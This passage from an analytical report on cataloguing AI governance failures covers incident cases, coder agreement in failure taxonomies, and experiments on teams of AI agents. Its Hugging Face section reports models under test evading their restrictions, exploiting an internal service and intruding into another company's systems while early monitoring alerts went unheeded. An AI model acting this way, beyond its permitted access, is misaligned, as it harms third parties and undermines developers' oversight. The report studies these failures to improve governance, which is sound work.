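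OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter in April 2026. *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, from the news aggregator Particle, also reports that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the attack and did not mention the flagged messages. If so, officials depended on the company to volunteer what it knew, as Cruise's regulators had.

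### Three chances to stop a test

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had received warnings for more than six weeks. In late May, an internal team saw signs that models under test were getting around their restrictions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

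OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an internal service failed, then took the service offline and repaired it. But the leaders in charge of the response did not grasp the significance of the models' actions, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Testing resumed on 7 July. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

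OpenAI accepts that it handled the warnings badly, though its wording varies. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". In the post, OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in how staff escalated the early signs.

Part of the explanation is how OpenAI classified incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It only later understood the cause as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways the developers did not want. The technical report adds that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of "safety" and "security" incidents.

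These labels can affect who hears about a problem and what they look for. A security team that finds a damaged service will naturally fix the vulnerability and restore the service. A team that studies how models behave might ask why the models were attacking it and whether they would try again. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, restored the service, and restarted the tests with the same kind of model.

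### How OpenAI's critics read the same events

Jake Williams, a security expert at the advisory firm IANS, argues in the firm's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's security team knew the models were exploiting an internal service and still did not add the monitoring needed to notice another attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence".

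OpenAI describes the main failure as a broken escalation path, because the people who noticed the problem in May did not lead the response in July. The people who led the response had enough information to act, according to Williams. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports his account. The company's repairs on 5 and 6 July included revoking the models' credentials and limiting their requests, so responders evidently saw the models as part of the problem, though they may not have known how widely the behaviour had spread.

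Outsiders can't settle this yet, because almost all the public information about the organisational failure comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, after all three missed chances. The company is still reviewing its response and has not explained why the May observations didn't reach the leaders who needed them.

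### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI's planned changes somewhat resemble a catalogue of governance failures rewritten as instructions. The company is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. It already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, so it had not completely overlooked the subject. Its promise to clarify who can decide suggests that "unclear decision authority" was at least part of the problem, even though on-call staff made a decision in June.

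The most useful change is probably that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. In June, the evaluation continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, responders are expected to pause even if they are only unsure. That could counter what Osadchyi and colleagues call authority drift, because letting the system run would now need a justification too.

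Not all of IANS's experts were impressed. Jessica Hebenstreit said the details made OpenAI look worse and that the company offered other organisations no concrete advice. However, OpenAI also paused some of its training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety and security work. It says these measures caused significant costs and delays.

It is uncertain whether anyone can make OpenAI explain the rest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, after 15 states had told it to preserve documents. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a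 model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was for internal research only. A similar gap in the tribunal's jurisdiction affected the nurse at the benefits office.

### The categories that recur

| Case | Was decision authority unclear? | Did escalation fail? | Did anyone answer for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | For assessing risk, yes. For stopping the tests, no. | Supervisors rarely looked at the footage. | The operator faced charges. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. |
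| Cruise | Press accounts mention a lack of coordination but do not show who could decide. | Yes, between the company and its regulators. | Leaders left, and federal agencies investigated. |
| Air Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Yes. The airline paid damages. |
| GPT-4o update | Apparently not | No. Managers heard the doubts and launched anyway. | OpenAI explained itself publicly, but no forum compelled it to. |
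| Tumbler Ridge | Accounts differ on who decided. | Inside OpenAI, no. Nobody told the police before the attack. | Altman apologised. |
| Hugging Face | Partly. OpenAI has promised clearer rules. | Yes, by OpenAI's own account. | State investigations had begun by August 2026. |

The most familiar entry, "unclear decision authority", fits Uber's missing safety manager and part of the Hugging Face incident. It does not fit the GPT-4o launch, where the people in charge could have said no. Using a catalogue only to check that every system had a named owner would have revealed Uber's problem but not OpenAI's in 2025.

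"Weak escalation path" fits more of the cases but is too broad to suggest a remedy. Uber needed somebody to look at its footage, Cruise needed to tell regulators clearly what had happened, and OpenAI needed the team that saw the signs in May to reach the leaders who were responding in July. A better escalation path would not have changed the GPT-4o launch, so catalogues should pay as much attention to what leaders do with warnings as to whether warnings reach them.

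Overseers also depended on the company for evidence in the Cruise case, the Hugging Face incident and, if Particle's report is accurate, the meeting after Tumbler Ridge. Arizona's authorities were in a worse position before the Uber crash because they had not asked for any evidence. Catalogues tend to treat accountability as a question of whether a forum exists. In these cases, it would often be more useful to ask whether the forum can get information that the company has not volunteered.

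### Entries for a better catalogue

A catalogue needs an entry for decision criteria that discount or exclude a relevant warning if it is to cover the GPT-4o launch and the Tumbler Ridge decision. In each case people considered the warning, but the test they applied gave it too little weight or none. A reviewer could look for this problem in advance by checking whether a few serious warnings, real or invented, would each change the decision under the existing rules. For example, OpenAI could have asked before April 2025 what it would do if the numbers looked good but the expert testers were uneasy.

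Uber's case needs an entry for a safeguard that stops working when someone removes a different one. Organisations could use it to check which other safeguards rely on a person or step they plan to cut, whereas "only one operator in the car" would be too specific to help most of them. Before the benefits office dismisses the caseworkers who review held payments, for instance, someone should ask who would then send the forms.

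The restart on 7 July 2026 belongs under an entry for resuming before anyone understands the cause. Leveson's method already includes this as an instruction that ends too soon, but a short checklist can easily omit it because such lists tend to cover who may stop a system without covering who may restart it.

Warnings that staff put in the wrong category are the most awkward addition, because more categories would give staff more ways to misfile them. OpenAI's division between safety and security was itself a small catalogue, and it probably helped to hide the problem. OpenAI's answer is to specify which teams must help respond to suspected misalignment, including both security and safety staff, but somebody still has to suspect misalignment first.

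## Whether coders agree and the categories are distinct

Researchers can misclassify a failure as easily as a security team can. If one researcher labels a case "unclear decision authority" and another labels the same case "weak escalation path", any count based on their labels depends on who read the case.

### What a sound classification has to do

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values. The values in each dimension must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so every case has exactly one. The question "could anyone have suspended the system?" with the answers yes, no and unknown would qualify as a dimension. A list of failure modes usually would not, because one incident can involve several of them.

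They also want a taxonomy to be concise enough to use, robust enough to separate cases that really differ, comprehensive, open to new categories, and explanatory, meaning that readers learn something useful about a case from where it is placed. The first two criteria conflict. "Weak escalation path" is concise, but it covered at least four different problems in the Robodebt case, and splitting it into four would make the list longer. A catalogue with no entry for managers who hear a warning and reject it isn't comprehensive, because the GPT-4o launch wouldn't fit any of its categories.

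Nickerson and colleagues start from a taxonomy's purpose and ask which features matter for it, since they think nobody can define a "correct" taxonomy. A regulator comparing agencies and a manager looking for gaps may therefore need different categories for the same failures. The only sufficient test of usefulness they offer is whether other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

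Many taxonomies are published without an evaluation, so catalogues of AI governance failures are not unusually careless in this respect. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) examined 164 articles on taxonomies of information systems and found an evaluation in only 56. The most common method was to apply the taxonomy to real examples, much as Iyer matched each cluster to an incident. Of the 160 articles that built a taxonomy, only 76 made clear whether its categories were mutually exclusive.

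### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read 100 incident reports and decide, for each one, whether a warning failed to reach anyone who could act. They agree on 70. If both had tossed coins instead, they would still have agreed on about 50, with 25 double yeses and 25 double noes. *Kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general formula, which here works out as follows:

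kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A negative kappa means that the coders agreed less often than chance would predict.

Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common. If each coder answers "no" for 90 of the 100 reports, they will agree on about 82 by chance (both saying "no" on 81 and "yes" on 1). Actual agreement on 84 then gives a kappa of only 0.11. Coders using a catalogue with dozens of rare entries can therefore have high raw agreement, mostly from agreeing that a failure mode is absent.

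Researchers often call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how doctors classify broken shoulders, uses these labels but describes them as arbitrary. In the first example, coders with "fair" agreement disagree about 30 of every 100 incidents.

Iyer did not calculate chance-corrected agreement among the three managers who reviewed the framework, because kappa-like measures are uninformative when almost every answer is the same. All three gave the same rating to only 11 of 33 items. But Iyer had asked whether they recognised the scenarios, and managers who find every scenario plausible can still sort the same incident into different categories.

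### Ten incidents at MIT

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. To evaluate it, the team first needed to know how well people agree with each other. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. They rated the severity of ten kinds of harm, chose a risk level under the EU's AI Act, and recorded the cause and the type of risk.

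The reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint label for each rating.

MIT compared eight language models with these joint labels. Four did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five classifications. But the team had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, and MIT plans to check future versions on incidents it has set aside. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because each reviewer had to match another person's first attempt, while the models had to match labels that two people had already discussed, which probably contained fewer mistakes. On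 severity, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, which was not hard to exceed.

Ten incidents are too few to show much about agreement. If two people agree on 7 of 10, their agreement over a large number of similar incidents could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, but they are all ratings of the same ten incidents, so they are not 100 separate tests.

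The pilot did not test any organisational failure mode. Reviewers were not asked to identify who could have stopped the system or what happened to the warnings. They probably would not have agreed better on those questions, because news reports contain little information about them.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the tracker's categories for causes and types of risk, has no better evidence that coders agree. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues recommend that coders from outside their team test the repository. Its domains also overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use, and the coder has to pick whichever seems more relevant.

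### Pilots, supervisors and organisations

Accident researchers have much more experience sorting organisational failures. Many use the *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed and first tested on military aviation accidents. Its 19 categories fall into four levels. The lowest two cover unsafe acts, such as a pilot's error, and the conditions behind them, such as fatigue. The upper two are closest to governance because they cover supervision and the organisation as a whole.

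Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 people with HFACS training to sort 95 causes from accident and incident reports. In a second session with 59 coders, kappa was 0.80 for the organisational level and 0.74 for supervision. Trained people could usually tell an organisational failure from a pilot's error but found it harder to choose a category within a level.

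| Category | Level | Kappa, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to correct a known problem | Supervision | 0.81 |
| Inadequate supervision | Supervision | 0.53 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | Supervision | 0.52 |
| Supervisory violation | Supervision | 0.50 |
| Organisational climate | Organisation | 0.82 |
| Organisational process | Organisation | 0.67 |
| Resource management | Organisation | 0.66 |

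Catalogues of AI governance failures need a category for people who hear about a fault and don't act on it, and "failed to correct a known problem" comes close. Coders agreed well on this category, probably because it describes a specific event. "Inadequate supervision" is vaguer because it could describe almost anything a supervisor does badly, and "weak escalation path" sounds more like this second category. But coders didn't always agree on which of the first two categories applied. In the first session, 36% of them put one of the causes under "failed to correct a known problem" and 34% put it under "inadequate supervision".

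The coders had an easier task than anyone who codes AI incidents from the news, because they received each cause as a ready-made statement and didn't have to work out what had gone wrong from a long report. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, the later journal version by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, adds that there were five causes for each of the 19 categories. The test therefore didn't show what coders do with a failure that fits none of the categories.

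Coders can disagree even when they are given the causes to classify. Olsen gave air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists in the Australian military a set of causes from 14 incident reports, and *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) reports low consensus in both groups. According to Ergai, they agreed on the category only about 35% of the time, before any correction for chance. Olsen's coders had trained themselves from a workbook, while Ergai's had attended two-day workshops.

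### A dispute over 147 subcategories

In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), who worked at the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that only six of the papers had specifically tested agreement between coders, and that five of those had found the system unreliable. In three of them the overall agreement looked acceptable, but mainly because coders agreed on which codes clearly did not apply. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground accident because its version of HFACS was unreliable.

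Shappell replied that the problem lay in the Defense Department's version, which had 147 extra subcategories. An earlier study by O'Connor supports him on this point. According to Ergai, the 123 naval and Marine Corps students in that study agreed 53% to 99% of the time on the main categories but only 24% to 43% of the time on the subcategories.

Burnham and Shappell could both be right, since a system can work at one level of detail and fail at another. Shappell co-invented HFACS, so he has an interest in the outcome, and he also helped supervise Ergai's research. The dispute is still a reason to be wary of adding a new entry to a governance catalogue after every scandal.

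Coders can disagree because accident reports leave things out, even when the categories are clear. Ergai notes that reports often neglect supervision and the organisation. Two careful coders may then guess differently about something the investigators never looked into. Most HFACS studies found relatively few organisational causes, but a study of Norwegian offshore accidents found at least one such cause in 74% of the accidents. Oil companies may have worse organisational problems than airlines, or the offshore investigators may have looked harder for them.

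### Agreement in hospitals

Results are similar in medicine when analysts are well trained and have direct observations. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues had three trained analysts apply HFACS to observations of heart operations. Kappa was about 0.64 in both studies.

Agreement is harder when people have to think of the failures themselves. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two hospital teams separately analyse how staff use the same two antibiotics. Most of the failures on each team's list were missing from the other's, and the teams scored the failures so differently that they would have set different priorities. This suggests that even a patient team may not be able to list most failures in advance. Starting from a shared catalogue might at least have reminded each team of failures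 the other had noticed.

### Can ownership and escalation fail separately?

Training coders won't help much if two categories mean nearly the same thing. Iyer considers whether this is true of ownership and escalation, which often fail together, but argues that they can vary independently. One team may have an undisputed owner for its AI agent but no alarm for harmful actions that don't cause an error message. Another may have excellent alarms but nobody with the authority to act on them.

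The argument is sound, but Iyer's scoring largely undermines it. Iyer scores a team's escalation by whether a failure has an accountable owner with a defined path, so a team without an owner gets zero for escalation however good its alarms are. The ownership cluster also combines incidents that nobody owns with alarms that nobody has the authority to act on, but an organisation could have either problem without the other.

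The usual definition of an escalation path has a related flaw. It requires the path to lead to someone with the authority to decide, so if nobody has that authority, the path automatically counts as failed. Coders can avoid this by asking separately whether the warning reached the people in charge of the system and whether any of them could have stopped it.

The answers were yes and no at the benefits office after the reorganisation, and no and yes when the team leader closed the forms. Both were yes for the GPT-4o launch, so that failure was of another kind. An office could also fail on both counts, making both answers no. Since all four combinations are possible, the two failure modes are distinct in principle. They might still occur together so often that recording them separately adds little. Researchers could check this by answering both questions for a few dozen well-documented cases.

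Moffatt's case against Air Canada raises a different problem, because Iyer accepts that it could go in either of two clusters. The chatbot's false statement belongs under autonomy, and the airline's later attempt to avoid liability belongs under ownership. This is a problem only if each incident can have only one label. Coders don't have to choose if they answer a separate question about each failure mode, as Nickerson and colleagues' dimensions would require.

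### Is inadequate accountability a failure mode of its own?

Accountability often fails because of an earlier failure. If nobody had the authority to suspend a model, a tribunal will struggle to find anyone who can explain why it kept running. If warnings got lost, the people in charge can say they never knew. Salahuddin and colleagues describe accountability failure roughly this way. In that sense it is mostly a result of missing authority and lost warnings, and a coder who records all three may be counting one problem three times.

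But accountability can also fail when authority and escalation both work, as it did when the office had suspended its model but no tribunal could hear the nurse's appeal. A catalogue should therefore split "inadequate accountability" in two. Cases where nobody can tell who was responsible belong under decision authority, while the lack of an outside body that can question the organisation or impose consequences is a separate failure mode. This lack of outside scrutiny may help cause the other failures, because managers who don't expect to be questioned have less reason to keep responsibilities clear.

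### Warnings that look obvious afterwards

Coders can agree and still be wrong, especially about missed warnings. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of the participants who saw the evidence as it stood before any flood thought one was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who saw equivalent evidence but knew that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure meant to reduce this hindsight bias had no significant effect.

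Someone coding a disaster is in the same position as the second group. Suppose the benefits office receives 400 forms in a year, nearly all about unrelated mistakes, and one form in March mentions shift workers. A coder who knows that the nurse lost her flat will notice that form at once and record a missed warning. The review officer had to pick it out from the other 399 without knowing which complaint would matter.

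A second coder would probably agree with the first, because both know how the case turned out. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared bias, so a high value could simply mean that hindsight biased both coders in the same way.

Researchers could reduce the effect of hindsight by removing the outcome from each file and mixing in files from offices where nothing went wrong. Coders would then mark the messages they thought required action. If they marked about as many in the files from uneventful offices, the "missed warning" category would do little to explain why the other offices failed. Some findings should still hold under this test. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt addressed the practice that later proved unlawful, so hindsight is a weaker explanation for why it looks like a warning than it is in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

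### When overlap does no harm

Categories don't always need sharp boundaries. Sidhu and colleagues see a benefit in having several overlapping taxonomies in one database, because people can use them to answer different questions. They also ask whether incident categories can be exclusive and exhaustive without being too coarse to be informative. Results from HFACS suggest that this is a real risk, because coders agreed most on its four broad levels, which are the least useful for deciding what to fix.

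Overlap is mostly harmless in a checklist. A manager who finds the same gap under both "no clear owner" and "nobody can stop the system" wastes a few minutes but still finds the gap. For incident records, MIT suggests that coders score how relevant each category is instead of picking one. The record would then show that a case like Moffatt's belongs in two categories.

Counting failures requires stricter coding. A regulator who announces that unclear authority caused a third of last year's failures needs coders who would independently reach roughly the same figure. The regulator also needs to say whether an incident with three failure modes counts once or three times. Otherwise, the share could rise from one year to the next because a new coder classified or counted incidents differently.

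## Whether catalogues help to foresee or prevent failures

A catalogue with blurred categories could still be useful if it helped people find weaknesses before they caused harm, and if fixing those weaknesses reduced failures. Researchers have made some progress on finding weaknesses in advance but have hardly begun to test whether the fixes work.

### A stress test of university rules

In a study of five Western Australian universities, completed in August 2026, Poudyal looked for governance gaps in 133 public documents before anything had gone wrong. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July, before scoring anything, so that the results could not influence the rules.

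The 15 scenarios form five families, each with three levels of AI autonomy. Under *augmentation*, a person stays in control. Under *delegation*, a person hands over a limited task and reviews the result. Under *autonomous substitution*, the AI system has standing authority to act with little review. In one family, for example, an AI system privately helps a student during a lecture, then attends a class in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal. Pairing each scenario with each of five universities gives 75 cases.

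Poudyal scored six links in each case from 0 to 3. The table applies the same links, with invented scores, to a student who wants to send an AI agent to a tutorial in her place.

| Link | Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Do the rules cover this situation? | 1 | The attendance rules assume that a person attends |
| Authority | Can a named person decide, using stated criteria? | 1 | Students should "consult the faculty" |
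| Coherence | Are the rules compatible? | 2 | No rule contradicts another |
| Procedure | Can the student tell what to do next? | 1 | There is a form for absences, but it doesn't mention agents |
| Safeguards | Do the rules protect the people affected? | 2 | Privacy rules cover recordings of other students |
| Adaptation | Will anyone notice and fix a gap? | 2 | A committee reviews the rules every year |

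Poudyal does not average the scores, because a good privacy rule does not help a student if nobody can decide her case. A case is "indeterminate" if authority scores 1 or less, or if scope, procedure or safeguards score 0. The tutorial case is indeterminate because its authority score is too low.

Suppose the university lets the dean of students decide and publishes the criteria, which raises authority to 2. The case is now a near miss but still indeterminate, because the student can't tell how to apply. If the university also sets out the steps and lets the student appeal, procedure rises to 2 and the case passes. Poudyal calls this "structured discretion", because the dean chooses the answer but must follow the rules in reaching it. A case counts as fully "resolved" only if the rules determine the answer and nearly every link scores 3.

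| Level of autonomy | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 55 |

The universities had a workable route to a decision in 16 of 25 cases of augmentation, 4 of 25 cases of delegation, and none of the 25 cases in which the AI system acted largely alone. The differences between families are more useful to a university deciding where to start than that last result, because every case in it failed. Four of the five universities had complete rules for delegated work on assessments, which they have worried about for years. All 15 cases about representation and identity failed, including the one in which an AI system only helps a student follow a lecture.

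### How much depends on one judgement

Authority was a broken link in the 50 cases where the documents named a role too generically. Advice to "name an owner" would not have helped these universities, because they had already named one and needed to connect that owner to criteria, a procedure and a route for review.

The other five indeterminate cases were near misses with no broken link. So missing safeguards, scope or procedure never broke a case in which authority was sound. The headline result depends largely on whether one researcher considered the wording about authority too generic.

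Few of those judgements seem to have been close. Poudyal's averages imply that of the 25 cases with adequate authority, 23 scored a 3 and two scored a 2. Either the documents fell into two groups, or the researcher tended to use the ends of the scale. A second coder could help to settle which, but the study didn't have one.

### A gap on paper and a failure in practice

The study can't show that these gaps lead to failures. Staff may have unpublished internal procedures, or may improvise well. Poudyal accepts both points and says the crucial question is whether the scores predict how institutions respond.

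Good documents can also hide a failure. The benefits office's rules still looked complete after the fraud model moved to the IT department. A stress test based on those rules could have given the office full marks for authority even though nobody could switch the model off.

Someone could check the method by returning to the universities in two years. Nine of the 25 augmentation cases were indeterminate, and these situations are common enough for real examples to turn up. If students in those nine cases got answers at least as quickly and consistently as students in the other 16, the gaps on paper did not matter much.

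### Coverage scores that follow from a premise

Iyer used coverage scores to compare three kinds of engineering team: one that writes conventional software, one that adds some AI components, and an "AI-native" team that builds agents. For each team, Iyer specified who owns what, what the team monitors, what triggers an alarm and who can stop the system. A program then gave the team 0, 1 or 2 points each for detecting, containing and escalating every failure that team could have.

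One of the scenarios resembles the vendor's update that widened the spread of the fraud scores without changing their average. Detection scores 0 because no alarm goes off at the vendor or the office. Containment scores 1 because the vendor can restore the old model once someone finds the cause. Escalation scores 0 because neither side thinks the problem is its own, which makes the total 1 out of 6. If the office's software were designed for uncertain scores and checked how widely they varied, detection and escalation would each rise to 1, for a total of 3.

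The AI-native team had a total of 2 or less in five of the 15 scenarios, while the conventional and mixed teams had no totals that low. But Iyer had defined the AI-native team as having no owner for three "surfaces": the descriptions of what each software tool does, the chains of actions that agents carry out, and the boundary with other teams. When Iyer gave each surface an owner and changed nothing else, all five low totals disappeared.

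Iyer reports this openly and presents it as having isolated the cause, though one would also expect it from a scoring system that deducts points for missing owners. Randomly changing other details of the model thousands of times left the main findings mostly intact, so they depend little on those details. This test can't show that real AI-native teams lack these owners, and Iyer's evidence for that comes from one public incident per cluster and the three managers.

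The comparison between teams also depends on leaving out failures that a team can't have. This is reasonable, since a team with no agents can't lose control of one, but when Iyer applied every scenario to every team, the conventional team scored worst. The scores don't predict how often any team will fail. A manager would learn more by asking who owns the three surfaces in their own team, which takes an hour and needs no simulation.

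### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

Researchers have tested some organisational repairs in experiments, but on teams of AI agents. In the main experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), either one agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

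The instructions set two targets that no program could meet together, so the agents had to choose what to give up. A program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the 95% target, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

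Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to find that it missed patients. When they did find this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a repair, the difference shrank to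 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

The explanation worked much less well on another task, in which agents had to build a news recommender that kept out misinformation but attracted many views. Single agents again did better than teams, by 12 points, but the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, a share that was not statistically significant.

The table gives the gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points. For sepsis, safety means the share of cases caught. For news, it means the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

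| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Write a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Name a lead and write a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Replace the team with a single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, appointing a safety lead was enough to make up for the disadvantage of working in a team. On the news task, it made almost no difference unless the project manager also wrote down what a safe system had to do. Doing both was the most reliable change on both tasks, though it did not fully remove the disadvantage on the news task.

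The changes that failed are at least as interesting for catalogue writers. On the sepsis task, reviews of each agent's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coding agents to report any safety concern to the project manager, which is an ordinary escalation path. The agents may have had nothing to report because they had never run the whole program.

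### Weighing the experiment

Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the changes at random and ran each combination of model and team about 30 times, so the lead almost certainly caused the improvement on the sepsis task. The explanation is less certain because the researchers did not assign the agents' testing, noticing and repairing. They told a language model how each run had turned out, then had it identify these behaviours in the agents' transcripts. This could introduce hindsight bias, although the model had to support every positive label with a quotation.

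"Safer" also has a narrow meaning here. A program that treats everybody catches every case of sepsis but costs $4,000 a patient. The researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows what the model does when it has full responsibility, but a hospital might reasonably want a different balance.

### From agents to offices

Human organisations have a similar problem, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on bystanders in emergencies and from Vaughan's work on the Challenger launch. But some features of the experiment made a safety lead unusually effective.

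The lead in the experiment could change any part of the program without asking anyone. According to *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, the people and committees responsible for AI governance in many organisations can only advise and have little connection to whoever runs the systems. A benefits office that appoints a "responsible AI lead" with no access to the payment software has not made the change that worked in the experiment.

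The lead also had no career to protect. It had a cost target, but no manager who would be angry if it missed the target, and no colleagues who had already promised the savings to a minister. We therefore can't infer from the experiment whether a safety lead would have stopped Robodebt, where the people who could have objected knew that their superiors wanted the savings.

Finally, the failure was easy to find because the agents had 400 patient records with the correct answers, and anyone who ran the program on them could count the cases it missed. The benefits office learns whether a held claim was honest only after a caseworker investigates, so its safety lead would need a well-drawn sample of claims as well as the authority to act on the results.

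A third set of tests is perhaps closer to office work. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with activities such as evading sanctions. Language models scored the results on ethics. Teams using Opus 4.1 scored lower than a single agent, but adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised their score above the single agent's. This fits the argument for giving warnings to somebody with no stake in the project, although the ethics lead again had explicit authority over the team.

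### Surgical checklists

Medicine has better evidence about what happens when people adopt a checklist. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) describes how eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist meant to improve communication and make care more consistent. Researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

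Hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, which allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, to compare more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals during a three-month period before each hospital introduced its checklist and another after. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

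After adjustment, the Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it doesn't prove that checklists are useless. But it is not compatible with the near-halving of deaths in the earlier study. Ontario's figures included many minor operations, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients or those admitted to hospital.

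One possible reason is that staff completed the form without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, was sceptical of such figures in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory, and where deaths fell only among patients whose list was complete. This may not show that doing the checks properly prevented deaths, because staff may have skipped items mainly when a patient was already in trouble.

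The early studies may also have exaggerated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know someone is watching, and hospitals where a new practice succeeds are more likely to publish. The large gains outside the original study came from hospitals that either combined a checklist with extensive team training, which Ontario did not require, or used a much longer list covering the whole hospital stay.

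Some people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and conclusions in an article from the health publisher Longwoods. Later evidence partly supports them. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a study of all acute hospitals in Scotland, where the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths, with no similar improvement among other patients. However, Scotland introduced it as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may explain some of the fall. The title of a review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, is probably a fair summary of the evidence.

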